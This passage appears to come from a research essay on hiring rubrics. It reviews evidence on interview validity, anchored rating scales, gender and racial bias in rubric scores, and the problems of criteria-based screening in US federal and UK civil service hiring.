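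*Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) distinguished task performance, the core duties of a job, from contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. According to Pin, it drew on 37 studies with 30,646 participants and found validities of 0.30 for task performance and 0.28 for contextual performance. Pin describes these as results for structured interviews, but Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (2024) describes low accuracy for structured and unstructured interviews alike. If the figures cover both kinds, they are roughly what a mix of structured interviews (0.42) and unstructured interviews (0.19) would produce. If they cover only structured interviews, they are well below the 0.42 estimated by Sackett and colleagues.

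Recruiting News Network emphasizes that interviews explain only 9% of the variation in performance. This restates the validity of 0.30, which is 0.09 when squared. By the same measure, a validity of 0.42 explains 18%.

### What anchored scales add

None of these comparisons isolates the rubric. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, work with a list of 15 components that can make an interview structured. Seven concern the content of the interview, such as asking everyone the same questions, and eight concern evaluation, such as using anchors or taking notes. When they examined 104 interviews described in research between 1997 and 2010, they found an average of about six components in each. The mix varied considerably:

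| Component | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| Same questions for every applicant | 74% |
| A rating for each answer | 71% |
| Anchored rating scales | 66% |
| Interviewer training | 52% |
| Same interviewers for every applicant | 13% |
| Combining ratings by a statistical rule | 11% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | 4% |

Some articles may not mention every component the researchers used, so the true shares could be higher. Even so, two interviews that count as structured may have little in common. The table also shows that researchers have rarely studied mechanical combination, although the evidence for it is fairly good.

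The most direct evidence on anchors comes from a 2002 meta-analysis by Taylor and Small, which Levashina and colleagues summarize. It covered 19 studies of interviews about past behavior. Reliability was 0.77 with anchored scales and 0.73 without them, and validity was 0.35 with them and 0.26 without.

Better agreement cannot account for most of that gain in validity. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so an increase in reliability from 0.73 to 0.77 would only lift validity from 0.26 to about 0.27. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors also make ratings more relevant to the job, because the people who write them have to decide what good work looks like. If so, anchors may help by directing interviewers' attention to the right things more than by making ratings consistent. But the gain could also come from other differences between the studies, since an employer that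 writes careful anchors probably writes careful questions too.

Experiments would separate these explanations, but few have been done. Levashina and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Maurer in which anchors based on examples of behavior improved both agreement between raters and the accuracy of their ratings. With these anchors, experts in the job rated no better than people who knew nothing about it. That is encouraging for large institutions, which often have to use reviewers from outside the applicant's specialty. Levashina and colleagues still call the science of rating scales "surprisingly underresearched", having found only four new articles on anchors since a 1997 review. That review had already noted that anchored scales were popular more because of their logical appeal than because of strong research.

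### When scoring becomes too detailed

Huffcutt's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, found that the more an employer standardized its questions, the better its interviews predicted performance. As scoring became more standardized, validity first rose and then fell. It was highest when interviewers rated applicants on several specified criteria, and lower both when they gave a single overall rating and when they scored each answer separately.

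Huffcutt's result is the main evidence that a scoring system in hiring can be too detailed, and it fits the previous section's arithmetic on narrow criteria. A single answer is a small sample of what someone can do. An interviewer who rates "dealing with distressed clients" at the end can draw on everything the applicant said, including a revealing remark in reply to a question about record-keeping, but scoring answer by answer leaves no way to count that remark toward the skill it reveals.

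This result should be treated with caution because Huffcutt compared interviews across studies, so employers that scored every answer may have differed in other ways. He also measured how closely scoring was tied to individual answers, which is not quite the same as how long or specific a rubric is. A panel could score each answer against broad anchors, or score a general criterion against a list of twenty items. Many researchers have also taken the opposite view of scoring each answer. Levashina and colleagues list it as one of 15 components of structure, and most of the interviews they examined included it.

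The caseworker rubric doesn't settle the matter because it has one question for each criterion, so scoring the answer is the same as scoring the criterion. An office worried about Huffcutt's finding could let reviewers use evidence from all three answers for every criterion, but this would bring back some risk of the halo effect. Nobody seems to have measured whether the benefit would outweigh that risk.

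Huffcutt's other results are easier to apply. Interviews predicted performance better when interviewers combined their ratings mechanically and when the same interviewer or panel saw every applicant. We would expect the second result if level noise matters.

### From interviews to written applications

Screening written applications differs from interviewing, and the meta-analyses exclude written answers. McDaniel and colleagues excluded a study of written responses to questions because it involved no interview. Levashina and colleagues define an interview as a personal exchange with spoken questions, and treat a written interview as a written test.

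Essay marking is closer in form. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in education in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007). They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when markers score several criteria separately and the rubric is topic-specific and comes with sample answers or training. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes the judgment valid. The research on essays and interviews therefore broadly agrees about consistency, and the education review gives no reason to expect a rubric to predict better just because reviewers are reading instead of listening.

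Reliability figures from essay marking don't apply directly to hiring, because they depend on how much the essays differ in quality. Applicants in early screening usually differ more in ability than candidates at a final interview, so agreement between reviewers should be higher in screening.

Agreement between two people reading the same application should be compared with agreement in a panel interview, where both raters also judge the same material. It does not account for the possibility that the applicant might have written a better answer on another day. A reliability of 0.80 between an office's readers therefore does not show that the office has outperformed the separate interviews, whose reliability was 0.44.

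Rubrics may also add less to application screening than structure adds to interviews. An important part of the advantage of structured interviews comes from asking everyone the same questions, which an application form already does. A rubric for the form can add only the part that comes from better evaluation. With résumés, each applicant chooses what to include, and a rubric can't make reviewers agree about an ability that one applicant describes and another never mentions.

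Schmidt and Hunter's older summary gives a little direct evidence on written applications, in the form of validities for two ways of scoring applicants' training and experience. The point method awards fixed numbers of points for things such as years of education or experience, and its validity was only 0.11. In the behavioral consistency method, raters score applicants' descriptions of past achievements that demonstrate an ability needed in the job, and its validity was 0.45. Sackett and colleagues lacked the information to revise either figure, and the 0.45 may well be too high for the same reasons as other estimates from that period.

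The gap is still striking, because both methods score written material by explicit rules. Two clerks using the point method should agree on nearly every application, since they only have to count. But what they count has little to do with later performance. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of years of job experience alone at 0.07.

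## Do rubrics reduce bias against groups of applicants?

Higher reliability does not remove group bias, because reviewers who share a prejudice agree with one another. A rubric might still reduce the bias by leaving less room for a reviewer's feelings about a group to affect the score. A few experiments support this, but there is much less evidence from real hiring. In the most detailed case study, the reviewers' scores still favored men.

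### Choosing the criteria first

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between a man who is excellent with clients but weak on rules and a woman with the opposite strengths. A manager who would rather hire a man can decide that clients matter most. If the strengths were reversed, the manager could decide that rules matter most. The man would get the job both times, and the manager would not have misjudged anyone's abilities.

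Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found this pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), a set of three laboratory experiments. In one, participants judged applicants for police chief. Some applicants had street experience but little education, others had the reverse, and the researchers varied which of them were men. Participants gave more weight to whichever background the man had. When participants committed to criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the preference for men disappeared.

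Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues knew of no other study showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias (*Can Rubrics Combat Gender Bias in Faculty Hiring?*, 2022). Uhlmann and Cohen's participants read short summaries and had no real job to fill. Committing to criteria also prevents only one kind of bias, because a reviewer can still give the same answer a 3 from one applicant and a 2 from another.

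### Scoring identical work

Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, tested that second kind of bias with 1,549 US teachers. Each teacher read a short piece about a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in second grade. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, Dashawn or Connor, chosen to suggest a Black or a white author. Teachers first rated the piece on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no further explanation. They then rated it again with a four-level rubric that described how well the writer recounted an event.

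On the vague scale, about 35% of teachers who saw "Connor" and about 30% of those who saw "Dashawn" put the writing at grade level or above, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. With the rubric, about 37% of each group rated it as recounting an event with some detail or better. Because the writing was identical, the gap on the vague scale is group bias in the strict sense, though a gap in ordinary selection rates may not be. The vague-scale gap would pass the four-fifths test that US regulators use, since 30% is about 86% of 35%.

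The result is less secure than it looks. Roughly 775 teachers read each version, so the margin of error on such a gap is nearly five points. The bias on the vague scale is therefore only just distinguishable from chance, and a small bias could have remained under the rubric without being detected. Teachers also always used the rubric second, and its scale was shorter, either of which might have affected the result. The two scales also required different judgments. To decide whether writing is at grade level, a teacher has to imagine what seven-year-olds can usually do, and expectations about Black and white children can affect that judgment. Whether a child has recounted an event with some detail, as the rubric required, is closer to a question of fact. A good rubric may work by narrowing the judgment in this way, but this one left out spelling, grammar and everything else a teacher might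 reasonably count.

Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn's account of the experiment, adds some exploratory results. On the vague scale, the gap was about 8 points among white teachers and 7 among women, with no clear gap among teachers of color or men. Quinn also measured teachers' racial attitudes with a reaction-time test and a direct question. Neither measure predicted who was biased, though fewer than half the teachers had valid scores on the reaction-time test. If that finding holds, an employer could not remove the bias by excluding prejudiced reviewers, and changing the scoring form would be more promising.

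Quinn thinks the findings may apply better to anonymous essay marking, where readers pick up clues about the writer, than to teachers marking their own pupils. The first screening of written job applications is much like anonymous marking, although a reviewer with two hundred applications has a harder task than a teacher with one short story.

### The number of points on the scale

Changing only the number of points on a rubric's scale can also change a gender gap in ratings. Rivera and Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied a North American university where students rated their teachers on a 10-point scale and later on a 6-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, women received lower ratings than men on the 10-point scale, and the gap was much smaller on the 6-point scale. An experiment in which participants rated the same lecture transcript under a man's or a woman's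 name gave a similar result. Rivera and Tilcsik argue that a perfect 10, unlike a 6 out of 6, brings to mind brilliance, which people more readily associate with men.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* studies an online platform that replaced its five-star customer ratings with a thumbs up or down, without announcing the change. Racial gaps in workers' ratings and income then disappeared. The researchers suggest that this was because customers had to decide only whether the work was good, and had less room to mark workers down slightly.

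These studies changed only the rating scale, not the criteria, so they are evidence about one part of a rubric. They also point to a trade-off, because a two-point scale hides small differences in quality along with small prejudices. That matters little if a platform only wants to find bad workers, but a great deal if an office wants to rank its ten best applicants. Even with a two-point scale, a reviewer's small prejudice can lead to the rejection of an applicant who is close to the cut-off.

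### One engineering department

Blair-Loy and colleagues studied how a rubric was used in real hiring decisions in an engineering department at a highly ranked US research university where 18% of the faculty were women. Over four years of searches, faculty members scored the written applications of 62 semifinalists, 32 women and 30 men, in six categories from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (4). Between 6 and 21 people scored each candidate.

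| Category | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Research impact | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Teaching ability | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Contributions to diversity | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Potential for collaboration | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Overall impression | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The gaps in the two research categories and in contributions to diversity were statistically significant, and the others were not. The form had criteria and a scale but no anchors describing what "excellent" or "fair" research productivity looked like, which makes it closer to Quinn's vague scale than to Quinn's rubric. The case therefore does not show that anchors would have failed to prevent whatever bias remained in these scores.

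In the eight years before the rubric, the department hired eight men and one woman. In the four years with it, the department hired six men and three women. Blair-Loy and colleagues warn that they cannot credit the whole increase to the rubric, and the numbers are too small to show that any of it was due to the rubric. If the four women had been distributed at random among the eighteen hires, three or more of them would have fallen in the second period about 29% of the time. If one more woman had been hired in place of a man in the first period, and one fewer in the second, women would have been two of the nine hires in both.

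Other things changed too. Women's share of US engineering doctorates rose from 15.8% in 2000 to 24% in 2019. Near the start of the earlier period, the university had introduced diversity statements, bias training and equity advisers, all of which may have taken years to have an effect. More than half of the semifinalists were women before anyone filled in a rubric, and if earlier shortlists had fewer women, the change in shortlists alone could explain the rise. The department also changed its meetings, which now began with a colleague presenting everyone's scores and comments without saying who had written them, so even a much larger increase in women hired would not show whether the scores or the meetings had caused it.

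### Checking a score against an outside measure

The scores are better evidence of bias than the hires. The 0.4-point gap in research productivity proves little by itself, since the men might have published more. Blair-Loy and colleagues therefore counted each candidate's published articles and found almost no difference, with an average of 16.8 for men and 16.7 for women. They then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the score varies with gender when other factors are equal, and found that women scored 0.36 points lower than men with the same number of articles and years since their doctorate. Each additional article added only about 0.02 points, so a woman would have needed roughly 18 more articles to make up the difference, more than the average candidate had published.

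The same comparison with the H-index gave a gap of 0.29 points. A researcher has an H-index of 12 if 12 of their papers have at least 12 citations each. The gap was widest, at about 0.7 points, among candidates with the lowest H-indices, who were mostly junior. It closed only at an H-index of about 17.5, well above the average of 12.

An article count doesn't measure quality. If the men had more papers in leading journals, or were more often the first author, reviewers may have had a fair reason to score them higher. The H-index partly addresses this objection because it counts citations. But Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech (2023) point out in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit* that men cite their own work more often than women do, and that the index isn't adjusted for years spent caring for children. A woman with the same H-index as a man may therefore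 have the stronger record, in which case the true gap is larger than 0.29.

The check works only for criteria that someone can measure independently. Scores for research impact showed a gap just as large, but Blair-Loy and colleagues did not test them for bias because the scores did not correlate with either article counts or the H-index. The benefits office could hide the names on a sample of the answers about applying rules, have someone mark them against an answer key, and compare those marks with the reviewers' scores to see whether the reviewers had been harsher on one group. An outside measure of how well applicants deal with distressed clients would be much harder to find.

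Blair-Loy and colleagues expected bias against women and used statistical tests that check for a gap in only one direction. A test in both directions would also have found the 0.36 gap. But another employer should not assume that its own bias is also against women. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, dispute the general claim that universities are biased against hiring women. *REVERSAL*, a researcher's post about three large replications of a famous experiment on hiring in science, reports bias against men where the original found bias against women. These disputes do not explain the gap in this department, but they are a good reason to test for bias in both directions.

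### What the other scores hid

Like the research scores, the written comments favored men. Coders who could not see candidates' gender found at least one positive comment for 86% of men and 63% of women, and at least one negative comment for 25% of men and 50% of women. Superlatives such as "outstanding" appeared for 32% of men and 9% of women. Reviewers also disagreed more about women. The variance in each candidate's productivity scores averaged 0.7 for women and 0.4 for men.

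None of this showed in the scores for overall impression, which were about the same for men and women. Blair-Loy and colleagues think reviewers may have let women's higher scores for diversity work make up for their lower scores for research. This complicates the case for combining scores by a fixed rule, which the research on interviews otherwise supports. Adding up the two research categories gives men 6.8 points out of 8 and women 6.0, while adding up all five specific categories gives men 14.7 out of 20 and women 14.3. Any bias in the category scores carries over into the total, by an amount that depends on how the rule weights each category.

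But a general impression in which one gap offsets another doesn't correct the mistake either. A woman with excellent publications and little diversity work would still lose points she had earned.

### Inside five search committees

Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues (2023) studied how search committees use rubrics in *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?* They observed 64 meetings and job talks held by five committees at four US universities. Each committee had chosen to use a rubric.

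Some committees used rubrics well. The chair of a chemical engineering search had members score a few sample applicants first, and they agreed that one recent paper as first author should earn at least a 3 for productivity. In an environmental engineering search, one member scored a candidate's research much higher than everyone else did, which the others might never have noticed without written scores. When the committee discussed it, the member admitted to raising the score because the candidate's research was similar to their own.

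Other rubrics contained criteria that could disadvantage some groups. The chemical engineering rubric gave points for research awards and funding, and committee members argued for advancing candidates simply because they had won one prestigious award. Culpepper and colleagues cite evidence that researchers from minority groups receive less federal funding and fewer citations. A gap in awards is group bias only if equally good researchers from some groups win fewer of them. In that case, a committee that counts awards correctly and agrees on every score can still reproduce the bias. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech describe a similar problem in a life sciences search, where reviewers gave low scores to some candidates whose research on minority populations they considered "too narrow".

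Committees also used weights that were not in the rubric. The chemical engineers had planned to discuss anyone with a top score in any of four areas. When too many candidates qualified, the chair said that a 5 for a diversity statement should not get as much discussion as a 5 for research, although the rubric weighted the areas equally. The environmental engineers interviewed a few people they were "really excited about", regardless of their scores.

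By the final stages, most of the discussion had little to do with the rubrics. Committee members talked about a woman's "energy levels", and in three searches they preferred candidates with Western accents, though communication style was not a criterion. This is a bad time to set the rubric aside, because a single remark can then decide who gets the job.

Culpepper and colleagues had no demographic records for the applicants and often did not see the scores, so they can show how bias might enter the process but not how much it changed anyone's chances. They also had no committees without rubrics for comparison, and they call for larger studies that include some. Such committees should not be hard to find. Fleming (2023), in *Lessons Learned*, interviewed members of 11 science and engineering search committees and found that many had used no rubric at any stage, even after a workshop that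 recommended one. Some members thought their field was too interdisciplinary for a rubric.

### Making bias visible

Researchers who have found bias in rubric scores still recommend rubrics. They argue that a committee that talks and then votes may be just as biased but leaves no scores to check. The engineering department could discover a gap of 0.36 points only because its reviewers had recorded a separate score for research productivity.

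Blair-Loy and colleagues want departments to include at least one rubric category that someone can measure independently. Before the meeting, staff should compare reviewers' scores in that category with the independent measure. The meeting should open with the results, including any candidate whose score looks out of line or divides the reviewers. Some faculty members in the department said this let them agree quickly on the clear cases and spend more time on disputed candidates, who were disproportionately women.

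The evidence that this corrected the bias is modest. Of the semifinalists, 47% of the women and 37% of the men became finalists, a difference that could easily be chance. Those percentages imply that 15 of the 26 finalists were women. Only three of the nine people hired were women, though some women may have turned down offers. Of the 56% of faculty who answered a survey, largely the same people whose scores contained the gap, 78% said the rubric may have helped them focus on objective criteria.

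A single search is also too small for the comparison to reveal an average bias. The department had about 15 semifinalists per search, so the estimate from one search would have been about twice as uncertain as the estimate from all four years, and the department could not have distinguished a gap of 0.36 points from chance. It could still have spotted one candidate with many papers and a strangely low score, but it had to pool four years of searches to find a general tendency. A large institution using one form in many departments could gather enough data much sooner. Until someone pools the data, the scores may look more trustworthy than they are, and a model trained on them could learn the same bias.

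### When a rubric is likely to help

The case for rubrics is strongest when bias comes from vague criteria that leave reviewers to decide for themselves what the job needs or what "good" means. An office can set the criteria before it sees any applicants and write anchors that describe things a reader can point to in the application. Quinn's rubric had such descriptions and the engineering department's form did not, which may partly explain why one gap disappeared and the other persisted, but the two settings differ in too many ways to be sure. A better test would give real hiring panels the same applications under different names, and give anchors to only some of the panels.

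Anchors won't help if the criterion itself, such as elegant prose, might favor a group for reasons unrelated to the work. The office has to find out whether elegant writers make better caseworkers, and drop the criterion if they don't.

A committee also has to use a rubric through the final decision. Culpepper and colleagues recommend a separate rubric for each stage of a search, so that a committee choosing among finalists has criteria suited to interviews and doesn't resort to judging candidates by their energy and accents.

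## What goes wrong when a bureaucracy relies on detailed criteria?

Search committees often stray from their rubrics, but staff who follow written criteria to the letter can also produce poor results. US federal hiring is a well-documented example.

### Self-ratings and résumé wording

*Beyond the checkbox* (Madison and Menchaca, 2025) reports that federal jobs draw more than 22 million applications a year for 250,000 to 300,000 vacancies. Agencies can't have an expert read them all, so most have asked applicants to rate themselves. A questionnaire lists the skills the job needs, and applicants choose a level for each, up to "expert". A personnel specialist then compares the résumé with the job's written qualifications, usually without guidance from the hiring manager. The manager chooses from the resulting list of applicants, called a certificate.

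In fiscal year 2025, 91.23% of job announcements under delegated examining, the standard route for hiring from the general public, relied on self-rated questionnaires alone (OPM, *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress*, 2025).

Managers often rejected every candidate on the list. Federal Times' *Can agencies improve hiring by letting current feds in on the process* (2019) reports that nearly half of the public postings for technical jobs at GS-12, an upper-middle grade on the federal pay scale, ended with nobody selected. Other reasons for leaving a job empty, such as a budget cut, are unlikely to explain so many failures.

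### What subject-matter experts changed

In 2019 the U.S. Digital Service, a government technology unit, and OPM tested an alternative called Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments, or SME-QA. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) describes pilots for information technology jobs at the Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Interior. People who did similar work helped personnel staff define what a new employee needed from the first day. These experts reviewed two or three pages of each applicant's work history, then held two structured phone interviews. Applicants had to pass both interviews to count as qualified, and personnel staff applied the legal preference for veterans only after that.

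| | HHS, earlier hiring | HHS, pilot | Interior, earlier hiring | Interior, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who qualified | 51% | 22% | 95% | 11% |
| Number who qualified | 124 | 36 | 73 | 25 |
| Number selected | 3 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

Managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the list, compared with a government average of 37 days.

These figures compare hiring before and after the pilots, and Interior's "before" figure comes from a single round. The pilots also changed several things at once, including the criteria, the people who applied them and the use of interviews, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. The Digital Service measured success by whether managers hired from the list, which doesn't show that the new employees did good work. Still, a process that passes 95% of applicants does very little screening.

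The new method had its own weaknesses. Eight to ten experts could not handle more than 100 to 200 applications, so each department closed its posting at midnight on the day it reached 100. Both postings were open for two days, which the Digital Service admits favored fast applicants and people with advance notice. One expert conducted each interview, and applicants who failed the first interview did not get a second, so nobody was likely to catch a mistaken rejection at that stage.

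Expert time also limited how far SME-QA could spread. The process took 50 to 60 hours, according to WorkScoop's *USDS wants to fix the ‘black hole’ USAJOBS with alternative hiring assessment*, though the experts said they would do it again. Later pilots replaced the first interview with written assessments or recorded answers. U.S. Digital Service's *Round Two Pilots* describes one search for product managers at the federal Medicare agency in which 12 of 238 applicants passed and managers selected 10 of them. The U.S. Digital Service lists 17 completed SME-QA hiring actions since 2019, with 6,450 applicants and 406 selections. By comparison, agencies posted more than 45,000 delegated-examining announcements in fiscal year 2025.

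### The federal rules since 2024

The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, gives agencies three years to start using technical assessments, tests in which applicants demonstrate skills the job needs. The administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 set an earlier deadline, requiring agencies to stop ranking applicants by self-ratings from September 30 of that year. That month OPM (2025) also announced a two-page limit on résumés.

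However, OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) still lets agencies use a self-rating questionnaire to decide who meets the minimum qualifications, as long as something else ranks the people who pass. Applicants can therefore still pass this first screen by exaggerating or fail it by being modest.

Progress has also been slower than the deadline implied. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026) reports that 34.3% of delegated-examining announcements used technical or off-the-shelf assessments in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. OPM's target is to have competency-based assessments for 75% of competitive positions in fiscal year 2026 and all of them by 2028. OPM plans for much of the growth to come from USA Hire, its online tests of general abilities such as reasoning, which need no expert readers. Robles's *OPM memo pushes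 agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) reports that OPM also urged agencies in August 2026 to use AI to speed up hiring. Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reports that a review of the standards for more than 600 types of federal job began in November.

### Britain's scored behaviors

The UK Civil Service has relied more on human scoring. Its Success Profiles, introduced in 2018, cover behaviors, strengths, ability, experience and technical skills. Global Government Forum's *A guide to Success Profiles* lists nine behaviors, including "Delivering at Pace" and "Seeing the Big Picture", and says that a vacancy usually names four or five. Applicants give evidence of each named behavior, and reviewers score it against a published description.

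That is much closer to a rubric than a self-rating is, but large numbers of applications force compromises here too. *Application of Success Profile Guides during delegated grade (EO-Grade 6) recruitment* tells departments to score every element in small campaigns. In large ones, they may sift by one lead criterion or give each application an overall rating on a three-point scale. Sifting by a lead criterion saves a lot of reading, but a strong applicant who writes one weak example may be rejected before anyone considers the rest.

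*Civil service recruitment* (Markson, 2026) reported in July that the government would replace Success Profiles with a model that "emphasises skills and expertise". The Institute for Government, a think tank, had called for more robust testing of whether applicants have the skills they claim. In *Government To Overhaul Civil Service Recruitment* (2026), a Cabinet Office source told PoliticsHome that the head of the civil service thinks the current rules are often too limiting and fail to attract talent from the private sector. These reports don't measure how well the behavior scores predicted performance, but the complaint resembles the American one, since both systems let applicants advance on their own descriptions of their skills.

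### Applicants copy the criteria

Once applicants know the criteria, they can tailor their applications to them. FedSmith (2019), a news site for federal employees, describes applicants who rate themselves expert in every category because they have learned that they won't advance otherwise. Madison and Menchaca add that people who know the unwritten rules paste the job announcement's keywords into their résumés, while skilled outsiders who don't know them drop out at the first step.

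Official advice encourages some of this. The Government Publishing Office's *Top Job Application Mistakes* warns applicants against submitting a résumé that doesn't match their self-assessment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tells them that reviewers "cannot infer experience from job titles or general statements". This is reasonable advice for people who have the experience, but people without it can follow the advice just as easily.

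If nearly all applicants rate themselves at the top level, the scores can't separate good applicants from bad ones. Any remaining differences may reflect confidence more than skill. Madison and Menchaca cite evidence that men are more likely to overestimate their qualifications and women to underestimate theirs, so self-ratings could produce group bias even if no reviewer is prejudiced.

Asking applicants to demonstrate a skill makes copying harder. MeriTalk reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told applicants for software jobs to expect coding tests instead of a box to tick. Written examples of past behavior are harder to fake than a ticked box but easier to fake than a test, because a dishonest applicant has to invent a plausible story, but a reader usually can't check it.

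### Reviewers fit the scores to a decision

A reviewer who already knows who should get the job can look for scores that justify the choice. *Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries* (Brady, Carter and Ellsworth, 2019) describes a 17-year-old who beat 600 other hackers in a contest to find security flaws for the Pentagon. The Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, wanted to hire him. Personnel staff twice rejected his résumé as insufficient for the proposed pay grade. After he expanded it to five pages, a specialist judged him qualified for a grade that paid less than $16 an hour.

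Senior Pentagon leaders eventually ordered the personnel office to hire him. The office used his original one-page résumé and hired him at a higher pay rate. His qualifications hadn't changed, but staff now had a reason to find them in the résumé.

This is a single case, told by the side that wanted to hire him, and the leaders were probably right about his ability. But an office that can find a page insufficient one month and sufficient the next could do the same for a minister's nephew, and the completed form would look just as correct. The search committees that interviewed people they were excited about, regardless of their scores, were more open about what they were doing.

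### Countable things crowd out the rest

The hacker had reported 30 separate security flaws, yet the standard for the next grade required experience in work such as computer operation or sales. Brady and colleagues joke that a year at Best Buy, an electronics store, would have qualified him. Verifying that someone held a job for a year is easier than judging whether they were good at it, so standards come to rely on length of experience.

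This problem is older than online questionnaires. Government Executive's *Predicting Performance* (2005) reported that most agencies awarded points for training and experience, and its table ranks that method last of twelve at predicting success on the job.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. Officials learn to follow rules as a means to an end, and gradually treat following them as the end itself. In one of his examples, officials refused citizenship to a Norwegian-born pilot because he had interrupted his five years of residence in the United States by joining an American expedition to Antarctica. The rule against inferring experience is useful because it stops reviewers from filling gaps for applicants they like. In the hacker's case, staff applied it to someone whose ability the Pentagon had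 already tested.

Reforms can fail in the same way. OPM can already report what share of announcements use a technical assessment, but it is still developing a measure of whether those assessments lead to better hires. Until it has one, an agency can meet its target by adopting a test that predicts very little.

### Discretion moves elsewhere

Detailed criteria limit a reviewer's discretion, but someone still has to choose them, interpret them and approve exceptions. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers invent shortcuts because they have too much work and too few resources, and that these shortcuts become the policy the public experiences. Keyword matching looks like one of these shortcuts. The U.S. Digital Service found that agencies did not know they could interview applicants before deciding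 who was qualified, although no law prevented it. In the hacker's case, the personnel office refused a memo from technical experts that linked his résumé to the standard, even though OPM guidance encouraged agencies to use such experts.

People who write the criteria have more power than any single reviewer, because a partisan question reaches applicants across the government rather than only those assigned to one reviewer. The Merit Hiring Plan added four essay questions to federal applications, including one that asked which of the president's executive orders mattered most to the applicant (E&E News, *Interior implements Trump’s essay requirement in federal hiring*). OPM's guidance bars agencies from using the essays as an assessment, but a hiring manager could still read the answers. OPM replaced the question in September 2026 after a court order (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order,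 OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*).

Hiring rules also have exceptions. Under the Chance to Compete Act, an agency can waive the technical assessment for a type of job if its head certifies to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and Congress that testing is impracticable, according to a Social Security Administration summary. Agencies that want to keep ranking people by self-ratings need OPM's approval. Managers can also avoid the competitive process altogether. The Digital Service told WorkScoop that only 20% of government jobs went through a competitive, public process, because managers had learned to work around its requirements.

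### When managers resist

In *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015), Frank Dobbin, Daniel Schrage and Alexandra Kalev used 30 years of data on 816 US workplaces to test how formal procedures affect diversity in management. Special recruitment and training programs, which involved managers in increasing diversity, tended to raise the share of women and minorities in management. So did public job postings and clear career ladders, which made opportunities visible. Job tests, performance evaluations and grievance procedures tended to lower the share of at least some of these groups.

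Their explanation is that managers resent rules that take decisions away from them, and find ways to resist. Formal procedures had better effects where a diversity manager or a federal regulator monitored the workplace, which fits that explanation. A manager who expects someone to ask about the results has less to gain from applying a test selectively.

Dobbin and colleagues did not study rubrics, and workplaces that adopt tests may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that formality alone is enough. They also cast some doubt on appeals, one of the usual remedies, because a grievance procedure is a kind of appeal.

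### The case for keeping written criteria

Most of these failures would be worse, or at least harder to find, without written criteria. An applicant who receives a 1 for applying rules can ask which rule the answer missed, while someone rejected for not being "the right fit" has nothing specific to dispute. The executive-order question was objectionable, but opponents could take it to court because it was printed on the form. If managers had asked it informally in interviews, applicants in different offices might never have known that others had been asked it too.

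Looser hiring systems also favor some candidates over others. The hacker got his job because some of the Pentagon's most senior leaders intervened, and Brady and colleagues concede that this can't work for more than a few people. An equally talented teenager without such allies would have gone elsewhere.

SME-QA is also a poor argument for abandoning criteria. Its experts set requirements before the job opened, used structured interviews and had to identify what each rejected applicant lacked. Personnel staff still checked that someone else could retrace the decision. The pilots replaced bad criteria with better ones and uninformed readers with experts, which took considerable time.

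### Protections around the rubric

A rubric gives everyone the same stated criteria and produces separate scores that someone can compare later. Many of the other protections people associate with rubrics come from the institution that uses them.

| Protection | Where it comes from | How it works in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Common criteria and scale | Rubric | British applicants can read the behaviors in advance |
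| Separate scores | Rubric | The engineering department could find the gender gap in its research scores |
| Relevant knowledge | Institution | SME-QA used people who knew the work |
| Training | Institution | SME-QA experts learned the rules of fair hiring before interviewing |
| Second reader | Institution | A different expert conducted the second SME-QA interview, but only for applicants who passed the first |
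| Recorded reasons | Both | A form has space for reasons, but a person has to write and check them |
| Appeal | Institution | British applicants can take a complaint beyond the hiring department |
| Monitoring of results | Institution | Regulators and diversity managers improved the effects of formal procedures |

Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot* describes the training, and U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments* describes the use of a different second interviewer.

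None of these protections can replace the others. An appeal can correct an individual mistake, but only if the applicant suspects one, and an applicant who loses two points for a foreign name sees only a low score. A second reader with the same prejudice won't catch the mistake either, so someone also has to compare results across many applicants.

Officials checked the first SME-QA pilots for adverse impact and told Federal News Network that there had been none on any group. With only 61 qualified applicants across the two departments, they could easily have missed a moderate gap. The federal government's current public dashboard covers far more hiring and lets users compare assessment methods by agency, job and outcome. But OPM leaves out applicants' demographic details, so nobody can use the dashboard to see whether a new test rejects one group more often than another.

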